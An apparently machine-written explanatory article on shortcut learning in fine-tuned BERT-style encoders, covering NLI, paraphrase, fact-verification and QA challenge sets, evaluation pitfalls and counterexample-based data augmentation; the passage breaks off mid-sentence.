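# Remedies for shortcut learning in BERT-style models: adversarial data, balanced training sets and debiasing ensembles

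## What shortcuts are and how fine-tuned encoders learn them

Shortcut learning is a failure of generalisation in which a machine learning model relies on a pattern that predicts the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the intended task. The model then fails on data where the pattern no longer holds. Papers on language processing often call this pattern, the shortcut, a "bias" or an "artifact". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new examples from the same source as the training data (in-distribution data) but fails on data from a different source (out-of-distribution data). Many rules fit the training examples, but fewer also work on new in-distribution data, and fewer still work on out-of-distribution data as well.

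"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the location and ignored the shape, so its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer separated the two classes. An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because classifying its pictures by location gives the same answers as classifying them by shape.

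### How a BERT-style encoder learns a task

Most research on shortcuts in language concerns pre-trained encoders, above all the model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). An encoder turns a text into vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). BERT is a Transformer, a neural network whose layers update each token's vector using the vectors of all the other tokens, on both sides. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Pre-training needs no labels. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in a corpus of about 3.3 billion words, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from their context. They also trained it to recognise whether one passage followed another.

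Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a single task with labelled examples. For a task about two sentences, the input is one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the sentences. The final vector of the front marker, $C$, stands for the whole pair. The only new component is a matrix $W$ with one row per label, which gives the probability of label $y$ for input $x$:

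$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})_y$$

Training adjusts $W$ and every parameter of the encoder, together $\theta$, so as to minimise the average loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct labels, not on how the model arrives at it. Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, and 90% of the examples that contain a certain phrase carry the same label, with the rest split evenly between the other two. A model with no information gives each label a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3, about 1.10, per example. If it learns only to output the phrase's label frequencies whenever the phrase appears, its average loss on those examples falls to about 0.39, without comparing the two sentences in each example. Learning any correlation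 between input and label lowers the loss in this way, whether the correlation comes from the meaning of the text or from the habits of the people who wrote it.

### The four tasks

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". This example is from SNLI, a corpus of 570,152 pairs introduced by *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Nearly all of its premises are photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs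 from ten genres of written and spoken English. Its "matched" test set uses the same genres as the training data, while its "mismatched" test set uses genres that the training data lack (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017).

In paraphrase detection, the model predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" as an example of a pair that does. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains about 400,000 pairs of real questions from the website Quora.

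Fact verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information. For example, a Wikipedia sentence describing Tim Roth as an English actor and director supports the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor." The standard dataset is FEVER. *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020) describes the full FEVER task, in which a system must also find the evidence in Wikipedia. In work on shortcuts, the model is usually given the evidence and only has to classify the claim.

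In extractive question answering, the model receives a question and a paragraph and has to mark the part of the paragraph that answers the question. In one example from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer, "Prague", is in a sentence about Tesla's uncles paying for the move. The example comes from SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning for this task adds two vectors to BERT, one for the start of the answer and one for the end, and the model scores each token by its dot product with each vector.

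### Kinds of shortcut

The simplest shortcuts are single words or short phrases, and negation is the best-known case. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that in the FEVER training set, "did not" goes with the label "refutes" 83% of the time and "yet to" 90% of the time. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) report in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that "Nobody" occurs 52 times in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions.

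Other shortcuts lie in the overlap between the two texts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, distinguish three versions for NLI, each a special case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
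- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

All three conclusions are wrong, but MNLI contains few examples that would teach a model this. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that agree with the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model can handle these by adding a negation shortcut to the overlap shortcut.

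QQP has the same gap. Only about 1,000 of its pairs consist of exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. In question answering, the overlap is between the question and one sentence of the paragraph. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) shows a SQuAD question about geological faults that repeats the sentence containing its answer almost word for word, so matching words is enough to find the answer.

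Position can be a shortcut in question answering when the label is the answer's position in the paragraph. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers lie in the first sentence. They fine-tuned BERT on those examples alone and tested it on the ordinary development questions, using F1, which scores the word overlap between the predicted and true answers out of 100. It scored 37.5, compared with 85.1 when fine-tuned on a random sample of the same size. That training set was artificially skewed, though. BERT trained on all of SQuAD does almost equally well whether the answer is in the first sentence (88.7) or a later one (88.6), so the milder skew of the real dataset seems to do little harm by itself.

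Finally, one half of the input may be enough to guess the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple bag-of-words classifier on the hypotheses alone. It classified 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label gives 34%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, whose premises come from new genres. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the same way for both sets, and the cues survived the change of genre. Research on the problem continues with *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which also starts from a hypothesis-only classifier, this one built on the pre-trained encoder ELECTRA.

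The same pattern appears on FEVER, where *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that the encoder RoBERTa reaches 61.5% accuracy when it sees only the claim and 88.9% when it also sees the evidence. Part of the claim-only figure could reflect world knowledge rather than shortcuts, since anyone who has read Wikipedia could judge some of the claims. Schuster and colleagues checked this with an older type of classifier. It reached 57.3% with pre-trained word vectors, which carry some world knowledge, and 54.1% with random ones, so world knowledge explains little of the effect.

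### How crowd-writing produces them

Much of this comes from how the datasets were built. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues showed each worker a photo caption and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the sample answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", respectively.

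Workers who have to write many such sentences fall back on a few methods, which leave patterns in the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses tend to replace a specific word with a general one, so that "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment. Neutral hypotheses add a detail that the caption neither confirms nor rules out, often a purpose or a cause. For contradictions, workers negated the caption or described a person as asleep, which contradicts nearly any activity. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is another clue, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Some workers seem to have made entailments just by deleting words, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. This is one source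 of the overlap shortcut. Several of these habits match the sample answers in the instructions. Gururangan and colleagues think it likely that the samples primed the workers, but left experiments with other prompts to future work.

Crowd-writing is a major source of shortcuts, but other ways of building a dataset can produce them too. Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. On SNLI, which was crowd-written, the model doubled the accuracy of the majority guess. In five of the other datasets, people only judged existing pairs, and the model beat the majority guess on two of these but not on the other three. It also beat that guess by 21 points on a dataset that software had generated from existing annotations, though there it seems to have used some real knowledge, for example that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

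FEVER's cues have a related origin. Annotators made false claims by altering true ones, and the easiest alteration is a negation.

### The standard challenge sets

To detect a shortcut one needs a challenge set, a test set in which that shortcut gives wrong answers or no help.

HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, targets the three overlap rules in NLI. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates on which the rule is right and five on which it is wrong, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose vocabulary that kept the sentences plausible, because a model might otherwise reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. There are two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", and a prediction of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "non-entailment". A model that relies on overlap will get the entailment half right and the other half wrong,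 as BERT nearly did.

PAWS does the same for paraphrase detection. Zhang and colleagues tagged each word in a sentence by type, then used a language model to find a fluent reordering that swaps only words of the same type. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" These swaps usually change the meaning, so the team also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back to get enough true paraphrases. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments use only pairs on which at least four agreed. The resulting dataset has 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, enough for training as well as testing.

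To build FEVER-Symmetric, Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote a second pair for each, with the same label but a contrary fact. For example, one original pair describes Tim Roth as English, and the new pair claims he is an American actor and gives invented evidence that agrees. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, two labelled "supports" and two "refutes", for a total of 956 pairs in the full set. Each claim appears once with each label, so any phrase in the claims occurs equally often with both labels.

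Adversarial SQuAD breaks word matching between question and paragraph. Jia and Liang's main procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" turns into a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement by rule: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
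4. Have crowd workers repair the grammar and discard sentences that contradict the true answer.

AddSent puts the sentence at the end of the paragraph, and the correct answer stays the same. It tries all the approved sentences and keeps the one that lowers the tested model's score most. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random and needs no access to the model.

Gururangan and colleagues created the "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI without writing new examples, by keeping the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. These subsets are less exact than the other sets because they exclude only the cues that classifier had learned. They can also contain reversed cues. For example, once the contradictions with "no" are removed, the word appears mostly with the other two labels.

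### Why the simple pattern wins

The loss function also helps to explain why a model that has found a shortcut tends to stay with it. For each example, the gradient on the score of the correct label is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that label. When a shortcut has raised $p$ to 0.95, the gradient is a twentieth of its maximum size. Only the counterexamples, where the shortcut points to the wrong label, still have large gradients, and for lexical overlap in MNLI they make up less than 0.1% of the training set. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) observed in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* that models pick up shortcut words at the very start of fine-tuning. Geirhos and colleagues write that gradient descent also favours simple functions, though they caution that its interaction with the architecture is poorly understood.

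BERT's reliance on shortcuts does not seem to come mainly from a lack of capacity. McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subject from object, yet it failed every HANS example that swaps the two. They conclude that the failure is due in large part to the training set, which gives BERT too little signal to use what it can represent.

*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) sorts the remedies by whether they change the data or the training. The first family adds counterexamples, or removes and reweights examples, until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The second keeps the data and changes the training, often with a bias-only model, a weak model that predicts the label from the shortcut alone, so that the main model gains little by learning the same pattern.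 Most methods in both families require someone to identify the shortcut first.

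## Measuring a shortcut before and after treatment

A debiasing result compares two models, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with the remedy. The measurement has four steps:

1. Train a baseline that can use the suspected shortcut and little else.
2. Split the development set (labelled examples kept out of training) into those the baseline gets right and those it gets wrong, and score the full model on each part.
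3. Test the full model on a challenge set for the shortcut.
4. Report each subset of the challenge set separately, over several training runs.

The baseline describes the dataset, so one is enough. The other steps apply to both models.

An ordinary test score cannot replace these steps. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) describes models trained on versions of MNLI with an artificial shortcut. As the share of training examples that fit the shortcut rose from 60% to 90%, accuracy on the original test set fell only from 84.1% to 83.6%. On examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 61.7%.

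### Building the baseline

If the shortcut lies in one part of the input, the baseline is a partial-input model. The procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) is to cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and score it on the reduced test set. The score is meaningful only when compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A stronger model finds more cues, so a weak model's score is only a lower bound on the accuracy possible from the partial input. On SNLI, a BERT-based hypothesis-only model by Feng and colleagues reached 70.1%, three points more than the bag-of-words classifier of Gururangan and colleagues.

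In question answering, the parts of the input are the question and the paragraph. Ho and colleagues cite an extreme case from bAbI, a collection of simple question-answering tasks. On task 18, a model that sees only the question gets 91%, while the best standard model gets 93%.

A hypothesis-only model cannot detect the overlap shortcuts because overlap is a relation between two texts, so the baseline for these shortcuts uses hand-made features. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) trained a linear classifier on five features, none of which encodes who did what to whom: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, what percentage of them do, and the average and maximum distance between the word vectors of the two sentences.

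A high score from a baseline that sees only part of the input is evidence that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model that sees the full input may not use it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) makes this distinction and tests the full-input model on altered inputs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar test to language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. The test moves a cue within the record of the run but leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

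### Splitting the development set

Gururangan and colleagues tested three pre-BERT models on "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best model, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports that BERT-base scores 84.6% on the whole matched test set but 76.8% on its hard subset, the examples that a simple classifier gets wrong. Shortcuts may not explain all of this drop, because some of those examples may also be ambiguous, mislabelled or just difficult. The change in the gap after treatment is therefore more informative than the gap's size.

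It also helps to count gains and losses separately, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* recommends. A gain is an example that the full model gets right and the baseline gets wrong, and a loss is the reverse. The difference in accuracy between the two models equals gains minus losses:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{baseline}} = \text{gains} - \text{losses}$$

On SNLI, DIIN beats the hypothesis-only classifier by 19.5 points. It gets 72.7% of the hard subset right, the 33% of the test set that the classifier gets wrong, which adds about 24 points. It also gets 6.6% of the easy subset wrong, which loses about 4.4 points. A remedy could increase both the gains and the losses by the same amount and leave overall accuracy unchanged. A paper that reported only the hard subset would then show an improvement and omit the additional errors on the easy subset.

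### What partial-input baselines miss

A dataset can contain a shortcut even if a baseline that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis scores low. Feng and colleagues show this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. When the premise contains A, B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. When the premise contains C, the same three words indicate different labels. Each code word occurs equally often with every label, so neither word alone helps predict the label, but a model that sees both can infer it without understanding either sentence.

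Real data contain milder versions of this. The same team gave their hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, which should be almost useless to a person. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so with the extra word the model solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The correct label is contradiction, and the most similar training examples pair crying children with premises about people smiling at cameras.

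So "hard" only means hard for one particular baseline. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that a baseline's success does not show which cue it relied on. A challenge set tests one named pattern, so its result is easier to interpret.

### Reading HANS by subset

HANS has six main subsets, one for each combination of the three overlap rules and the two labels. The table below gives the accuracy of untreated BERT-base on each subset in three experiments. The first is the original HANS test. The second is from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The third is the average of eight runs by Clark and colleagues.

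| Accuracy (%) | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, original test | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |
| McCoy and colleagues, 100 runs | 96 | 99 | 99 | 28 | 5 | 13 | 57 |
| Clark and colleagues, 8 runs | 96 | 100 | 99 | 49 | 8 | 22 | 62 |

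Later papers usually start from an average of about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the last row, BERT gets 98% of the entailed examples right and 26% of the others, which suggests a bias toward predicting "entailment" rather than a generally weak grasp of the problem. A model that always predicted "entailment" would score 100% and 0%, and would average 50%, the same as guessing.

The two accuracies also reveal how often the model predicts entailment. If $a$ is the accuracy on entailed examples and $b$ the accuracy on non-entailed ones, and the two groups are equally large, the rate is

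$$\frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}$$

BERT labels 86% of HANS examples as entailed, although only half of them are. People do not show this bias. When McCoy and colleagues had 95 crowd workers judge a sample of HANS, the workers got 75% of the entailed examples right and 77% of the others. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy.

Reporting accuracy separately for entailed and non-entailed examples matters even more after treatment. The product of experts, one of the remedies that Clark and colleagues tested, raises average HANS accuracy by 5.5 points to 67.9%. Accuracy on non-entailed examples rises from 26% to 71%, but accuracy on entailed ones falls from 98% to 65%. On entailed lexical-overlap examples it is 54%, only slightly above chance. A paper that gave only the non-entailed results could have reported a gain of 45 points.

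Most pairs in the QQP portion of PAWS are not paraphrases, so a model can score well by rejecting every pair with high word overlap. Utama and colleagues therefore report results for paraphrases and non-paraphrases separately.

### Variation between training runs

The 100 models of McCoy and colleagues differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, but their scores on non-entailed lexical-overlap examples ranged from 5% to 55%.

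Accuracy on individual sentence types varied even more. In the original HANS test, BERT failed every example that swaps subject and object. Over the 100 runs, accuracy on these examples ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, so a score of zero is one possible outcome of fine-tuning rather than a fixed property of BERT. Accuracy on passives, however, never exceeded 4%.

One might expect 30,000 test examples to average out such differences. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why they do not. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a trained model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise. The variance of accuracy over training runs then has two parts:

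$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

Scores vary between training runs partly because results on individual examples vary independently, and partly because they rise and fall together. Independent variation matters less as the test set grows, but shared variation remains, and examples from the same HANS template tend to vary together. Over ten BERT runs, the standard deviation on HANS was 1.51 points, whereas independent variation alone would have given 0.10. A confidence interval based on the number of HANS examples will therefore be far too narrow. On matched MNLI, the standard deviation was 0.24, and independent variation alone would have given 0.18. The hard subset of SNLI, which consists of varied sentences by many writers, was much steadier than HANS, at 0.40.

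Picking the run with the best ordinary validation score does not help either. Zhou and colleagues found that checkpoints' scores on the standard sets correlated closely with each other but poorly with scores on challenge sets. The benefit can be tiny even in-distribution. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, in which the top 15% by validation score were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

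How much, then, is a five-point gain on HANS worth? The eight untreated runs of Clark and colleagues ranged from 58.0% to 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.35 points. The eight runs with the product of experts ranged from 60.6% to 71.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.71. With $n$ runs of each model, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.35^2 + 3.71^2}{n}} \approx \frac{4.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

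With one run each of the treated and untreated models, a remedy with no average effect would appear to gain five points or more about one time in eight, if scores are roughly normally distributed. With three runs of each, the 95% confidence interval around an observed gain of five points goes from about −3 to 13. With five runs it goes from about 0 to 10, and with eight from about 2 to 8. A five-point gain from one to three runs is therefore weak evidence of any gain. The spread also depends on the setup. Utama and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.1 for untreated BERT and 2.6 for the product of experts. A paper should give the spread for both models, because the treated one may well be less stable.

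### Choosing settings without the challenge set

Many remedies have a setting that controls how strongly they discourage the shortcut. Ordinary validation data are poorly suited to choosing this setting because models that use the shortcut score well on them, and most challenge sets have no development set. Clark and colleagues had this problem with Learned-Mixin +H, one of their methods, which needs a penalty weight. Following earlier work, they chose the weight on the test set, and they called this an important caveat. The chosen weights were 0.03 for HANS and 2.0 for Adversarial SQuAD, so a value that works on one task may be far off on another. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) also describes model selection on HANS and marks which of the methods in its comparison did the same.

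Zhou and colleagues tested how much checkpoint selection alone can raise accuracy on HANS. They used 80% of HANS to choose the best checkpoint of each untreated BERT run and tested it on the other 20%. Mean accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 61.6% when they chose checkpoints on MNLI. This 2.7-point increase, achieved without debiasing, would be more than half of a five-point gain.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) documents a worse case in visual question answering, where models answer questions about images. The challenge set VQA-CP changes how common each answer is for each question type between training and test, and in practice nearly inverts the frequencies. Most methods the paper surveys used the test set for model selection, which favours models that exploit the inversion. A baseline that ignored the image and sampled answers in inverse proportion to their training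 frequency beat the best published methods on some question types. HANS offers some protection against this, since a model that reversed the overlap rule would fail on the half of the examples that are entailed.

The design of the bias-only model can also draw on knowledge of the test set. For Adversarial SQuAD, Clark and colleagues tried two versions of a word-matching model. One ignored pronouns and numbers, because the distractor sentences never share these with the question. Learned-Mixin +H scored 51.8 F1 on AddSent with this version and 48.3 with the general one. They attribute the difference to the first version's closer fit with the way the test set was built.

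Several honest options remain:

- Ordinary validation data can settle the learning rate and the number of epochs. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) uses in-distribution accuracy for all new settings. For the strength of the debiasing itself, this will tend to favour the weakest setting, since removing a useful shortcut usually costs some in-distribution accuracy.
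- The easy and hard parts of the development set can serve as validation data, with equal weight on each. The hard part alone would reward a model that reverses the shortcut.
- A challenge set with a related but different shift could act as a development set. Clark and colleagues considered this but had no such set for any of their tasks.
- An artificial shortcut provides unlimited validation data. In one of their experiments, a token at the start of the hypothesis matches the label 80% of the time in training and is random at test time. It is uncertain whether the best setting carries over to a natural shortcut.
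- Some methods have nothing to tune. Utama and colleagues present this as an advantage of theirs, confidence regularisation.

### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

HANS and PAWS are still used to test much larger models. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports results on both, along with three benchmarks of general ability to check that debiasing has not made the model worse at other tasks. Including a second challenge set was useful because it revealed that Razor, an earlier method, did worse on PAWS than ordinary fine-tuning.

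Researchers now apply baselines that see only part of the input to new kinds of data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds hypothesis cues in NLI examples written by language models, so replacing crowd workers with models does not remove the problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies position-only baselines to five benchmarks that ask at which step a run failed. On one of them, τ-bench, replaying the runs verified a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. Where such steps are rare, the labelled step is nearly always where the agent gave up, so always picking the last step is nearly always right. When the researchers scored only the failures with a verified step, the best score achievable from position alone fell to near chance.

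Repeated runs have become more common too. *CausalAPM* (2023) averages over five random seeds, citing the high variance of earlier results. Five seeds are enough to establish a ten-point gain on HANS, but barely enough to establish a five-point gain.

### A checklist for reading a debiasing result

- Does the untreated model come from the same code as the treated one? Published averages for untreated BERT-base on HANS range from 55% to 62%.
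- Are there separate scores for examples where the shortcut is right and where it is wrong?
- How many runs of each model are there, and what is the spread of each?
- Which data determined the settings and the checkpoint?
- Did the designers of the bias-only model use details of how the challenge set was made?
- Do the in-distribution and challenge scores come from the same trained model?
- Is there a test for a shortcut that the remedy did not target?

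## Adding counterexamples and adversarially collected data

The most direct remedy for a shortcut is to add training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so that relying on it raises the training loss. Rules can generate these counterexamples with little effort, but only for a pattern that someone has already identified. People can find new patterns by writing examples that fool a live model, but each example takes much more work. Both methods can also introduce new shortcuts.

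### Distractor sentences in question answering

Jia and Liang tried this remedy on BiDAF, a question-answering network from before BERT. AddSent, their procedure for adding a misleading sentence to the end of a paragraph, normally has crowd workers repair the machine-generated sentence. That would have cost too much for the whole SQuAD training set, so they used the unrepaired sentences. Training BiDAF on the original and altered examples together raised its F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4, while its F1 on ordinary questions fell only from 75.8 to 75.1.

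Most of the gain disappeared when the distractors were changed slightly. In a variant called AddSentMod, the added sentence comes at the start of the paragraph and the fake answers are different, with "Charles Babbage" replacing "Jeff Dean" as the fake person. On this variant, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original model scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Both rules worked on the altered training examples, in which the last sentence never held the answer and each answer type always had the same fake answer.

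Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both regularities. Their version, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random position and takes the fake answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer. A name that is wrong in one paragraph may then be right in another. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on data in which 20% of the examples had distractors, and measured F1 on five test sets:

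| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor at random position | Distractor first, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The distractor's position mattered more than the choice of fake answers. A model trained with distractors only at the start scored 79.8 when the test distractor was also at the start and 60.2 when it was at the end. Training with a fixed list of fake answers lowered the score by only about three points on a test with a different list.

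Better data did not fix every error, because AddSent often swaps a word for its antonym and the model's word vectors represent antonyms poorly. Wang and Bansal therefore added input features that mark synonyms and antonyms shared between question and paragraph. With ordinary training, the features raised the AddSent score by only two points, to 44.6, probably because SQuAD has few examples in which an antonym decides the answer. When trained on AddSentDiverse, the model with these features scored 78.9 on AddSent and regained nearly all of its loss on ordinary questions. All these test sets contain distractors built by nearly the same rules, so the results provide little evidence about how the model handles other kinds of misleading text.

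### Word order in natural language inference

In NLI, the counterexamples to the lexical overlap shortcut are pairs that share their words but not their meaning. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, generated them from MNLI itself. Their most effective procedure, inversion, works as follows:

1. Search the parse trees that come with MNLI for hypotheses with a subject, a transitive verb and an object.
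2. Discard the original premise and use the hypothesis as the new premise.
3. Swap its subject and object to make the new hypothesis.
4. Label the pair "neutral".

The premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" is paired with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some sentences are odd, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage", and some labels are wrong. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too. This noise did no visible harm, as accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

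The team added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times with each set. The table compares the mean HANS accuracy with that of the 100 untreated runs described earlier.

| HANS subset (accuracy, %) | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed: lexical overlap | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Non-entailed: subsequence | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Non-entailed: constituent | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
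| Entailed: lexical overlap | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Entailed: subsequence | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |
| Entailed: constituent | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| Average | 57 | 60 | 63 | 62 |

Adding 405 examples, about 0.1% of the training set, has a large effect because few MNLI examples bear on the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted only about 2,400, and the rule is right for 89% of them. Adding 405 counterexamples lowers that share to about 76%, and adding 1,215 lowers it to about 59%. The relevant measure is therefore the number of counterexamples relative to the examples where the shortcut applies, rather than to the whole dataset.

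The improvement went beyond swapped subjects and objects. With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy on non-entailed sentences with relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, and on those with prepositional phrases from 41% to 89%. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represents who did what to whom in these sentences, but that training on MNLI does too little to make it use this information. Accuracy on passives rose only from 1% to 13%, and training on 1,215 passive examples instead left it at 1%, so BERT may not have learned enough about this construction in pre-training.

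Much of the headline gain comes from the model predicting entailment less often. Accuracy on non-entailed overlap examples rose by 45 points, but on entailed ones it fell by 19. Accuracy over the two groups together still rose, from 62% to 75%. The model may predict entailment less often partly because every inverted pair is labeled "neutral", so it could learn from them that shared words in a new order never mean entailment. A mixed set of 405 inversions and passives, which included reordered sentences that do entail each other, gave a better balance. Accuracy was 64% on the non-entailed overlap examples and 92% on the entailed ones, and the HANS average was 65%, though from only five runs.

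The gains also depend on how closely the added examples resemble the test. McCoy and colleagues had earlier added examples of all 30 HANS sentence types to MNLI. Models trained on this mixture did well on HANS, but could have memorised the templates. On a separate set of overlap examples, the gain was large for short sentences and modest for long ones, which were less like those in HANS.

### Inoculation: what a small dose reveals

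A model may fail a challenge set because its training data lacked such examples, or because it cannot learn to handle them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to tell these cases apart:

1. Train the model on the original dataset and score it on both the original and the challenge test sets.
2. Continue training on a small sample of challenge examples, and stop once the score on the original development set has not improved for five epochs.
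3. Score the model on both test sets again, and repeat with samples of different sizes.

The result depends on what happens to both scores:

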